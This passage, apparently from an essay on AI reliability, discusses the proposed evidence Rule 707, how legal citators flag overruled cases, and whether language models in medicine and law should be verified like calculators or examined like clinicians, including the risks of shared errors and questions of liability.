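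Separate rules apply when someone offers a machine's output in court as proof of a fact, for example an AI system's estimate of what caused a patient's injury. If a doctor gave that opinion, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would require the party calling the doctor to show that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. A party who submitted the machine's output without an expert witness might avoid that scrutiny.

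In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, and it took comments until February 2026. The rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same conditions as expert testimony. It is not in force, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

The draft exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as a thermometer, so a court can accept that output without inquiry but should question the output of other devices as it would an expert's testimony. A party relying on a language model would presumably have to show which version produced the output and how reliable that version was on the kind of question at issue. An opponent could ask for the same question to be run again, and the system would be hard to defend if its answer changed.

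### How lawyers learn that a case has fallen

Lawyers had to keep track of changing law long before they had language models, and they use citators to do it. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and records how each one treated it. The main American ones are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. When a court overrules a case, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The publisher adds the new decision to its collection, and software identifies the cases it cites.
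2. Editors trained in law read how the decision treats them and assign labels such as "followed", "distinguished" or "overruled".
3. The citator puts a warning symbol on the earlier case, with a link to the decision that caused it.
4. A lawyer who opens the earlier case sees the symbol and reads the later decision to find out what has changed.

The fourth step matters because a red flag in KeyCite means only that a case is no longer good law for at least one of its points. *Chevron* can therefore carry a red flag even though its holding on the Clean Air Act is still binding. A program that took the flag to mean that the whole case was bad law would make the error the Supreme Court warned against.

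KeyCite also warns when a case has not itself been overruled but relies on one that has. This addresses the problem that Magesh and colleagues found in a legal research tool, which cited a valid decision for a rule that was no longer law. For decisions that relied on *Chevron*, however, a lawyer cannot tell from the warning whether the old result still holds, because the courts of appeals disagree.

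Citators make mistakes too. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared three of them in 2018 and found that Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments in a sample. Most of the errors were not of the most serious kind, and the services have changed since. The study is still a reason not to treat a citator's label as a Reference in the strict sense. The label is an editor's reading of the authority, which is the later court's opinion.

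A citator is useful to an auditor because an editor's label links back to a dated decision, so anyone can check and challenge the label. The same is true of a research tool that draws on a citator, as long as it shows the lawyer both the label and the link.

### Should a model be verified like a calculator or examined like a clinician?

The FDA's paper leans towards examination. Engineers who want language models held to a calculator's standard would ask for proof that a correction worked, or at least a statistical certificate. Each side relies on several premises, some better supported than others.

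A model's inputs are open-ended, so it can't be checked completely, which is one reason to examine it on a sample of cases. Parts of a system can still be verified. A pharmacist can test all 300 combinations in the metformin program from the previous section, so testing only a sample, as one would examine a doctor, would give up certainty for no reason.

Another premise is that nobody needs to look inside the system. Hospitals trust surgeons without knowing how their neurons work, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that inspecting a system's mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify relying on it. The history of the Pentium is good evidence that inspection isn't sufficient. Intel's engineers could read every entry in the chip's division table, but the chip still went on sale with five wrong entries.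 Similarly, ROME's designers knew exactly which weights they had changed, but they couldn't tell from that how the model would answer a negated question.

The first half is generally right but can still mislead. Inspection is not necessary where there is a long record of results, as with aspirin. It becomes more valuable when the record is short, the errors are rare or the system has just changed. Bryant's check of the Pentium gave a guarantee that no number of examples could have given, but it depended on a definition of the right result. Without such a definition for a language model's weights, inspecting them offers much less. This is a reason not to require inspection before today's models are used, but inspection can still be useful in the parts of a system where such a definition exists.

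Examinations also assume that a good answer in the test predicts good answers elsewhere. For people, this assumption rests on long experience of how knowing one thing relates to knowing another. An examiner who hears a pharmacist state the limit of 30 doesn't usually ask whether 27 is below it, or check that the pharmacist would give the same limit in a true-or-false question. A language model that states the limit correctly may still fail those other questions, as the true-or-false tests of edited models showed. An examination designed for people therefore leaves out the questions on which a model is most likely to surprise its examiner. Examiners can fix this by testing each fact in several formats, which makes the examination longer.

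The next assumption is that the examined party stays the same. Doctors forget things and fall behind, which is why many have to renew their certification, but their knowledge changes gradually. A provider can replace a model overnight under the same name. Defenders of examination can answer that the model should then retake the exam, which is what the FDA has in mind, and that a machine can answer a thousand questions in minutes. This works if the hospital knows about the update and can delay it until the results are in, but it fails for a remote service whose supplier gives no notice.

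The strongest reply to the clinical comparison is that many users share a model's errors. Suppose 1,000 clinics each employ one doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1% chance of having missed the new metformin limit. On average, ten clinics will give the old advice, and the number will almost never exceed 30. Now suppose all 1,000 clinics use the same model, which has a 1% chance of having missed the limit. The average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no clinic gives the old advice and a 1% chance that all of them do.

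Second opinions lose their value in the same way. If two doctors each err on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If both consult the same model, the figure may be close to 5%. The difference is smaller in practice than these numbers suggest, because real doctors aren't fully independent, having read the same guidelines and attended the same lectures, and because a model's answers vary with the wording of a question and the documents it retrieves.

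Shared errors can be easier to correct. Once somebody finds the outdated limit, the developer can correct it in all 1,000 clinics at once, whereas a regulator that wants to correct ten doctors has to find them first. How much this helps depends on how quickly the error is found. A bad correction would also reach all 1,000 clinics at once. A model in wide use therefore needs a higher pass mark than a single doctor, and releasing an update to a few clinics first would limit the damage if it is wrong.

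Finally, a licence records that someone passed an examination, and it also attaches duties to that person, whom a patient can sue and a board can suspend. Lawyers who file cases invented by a chatbot lose money and are sometimes removed from the lawsuit, and the chatbot's developer usually isn't before the court. A model has no licence, so a person or company has to answer for its mistakes. The provider groups that wrote to the FDA want the developer to be responsible, while the courts have so far penalised the professional who signed. Holding professionals responsible is fair only if they can find out which version of the model they are using, what has changed in it and how it performed in its latest test.
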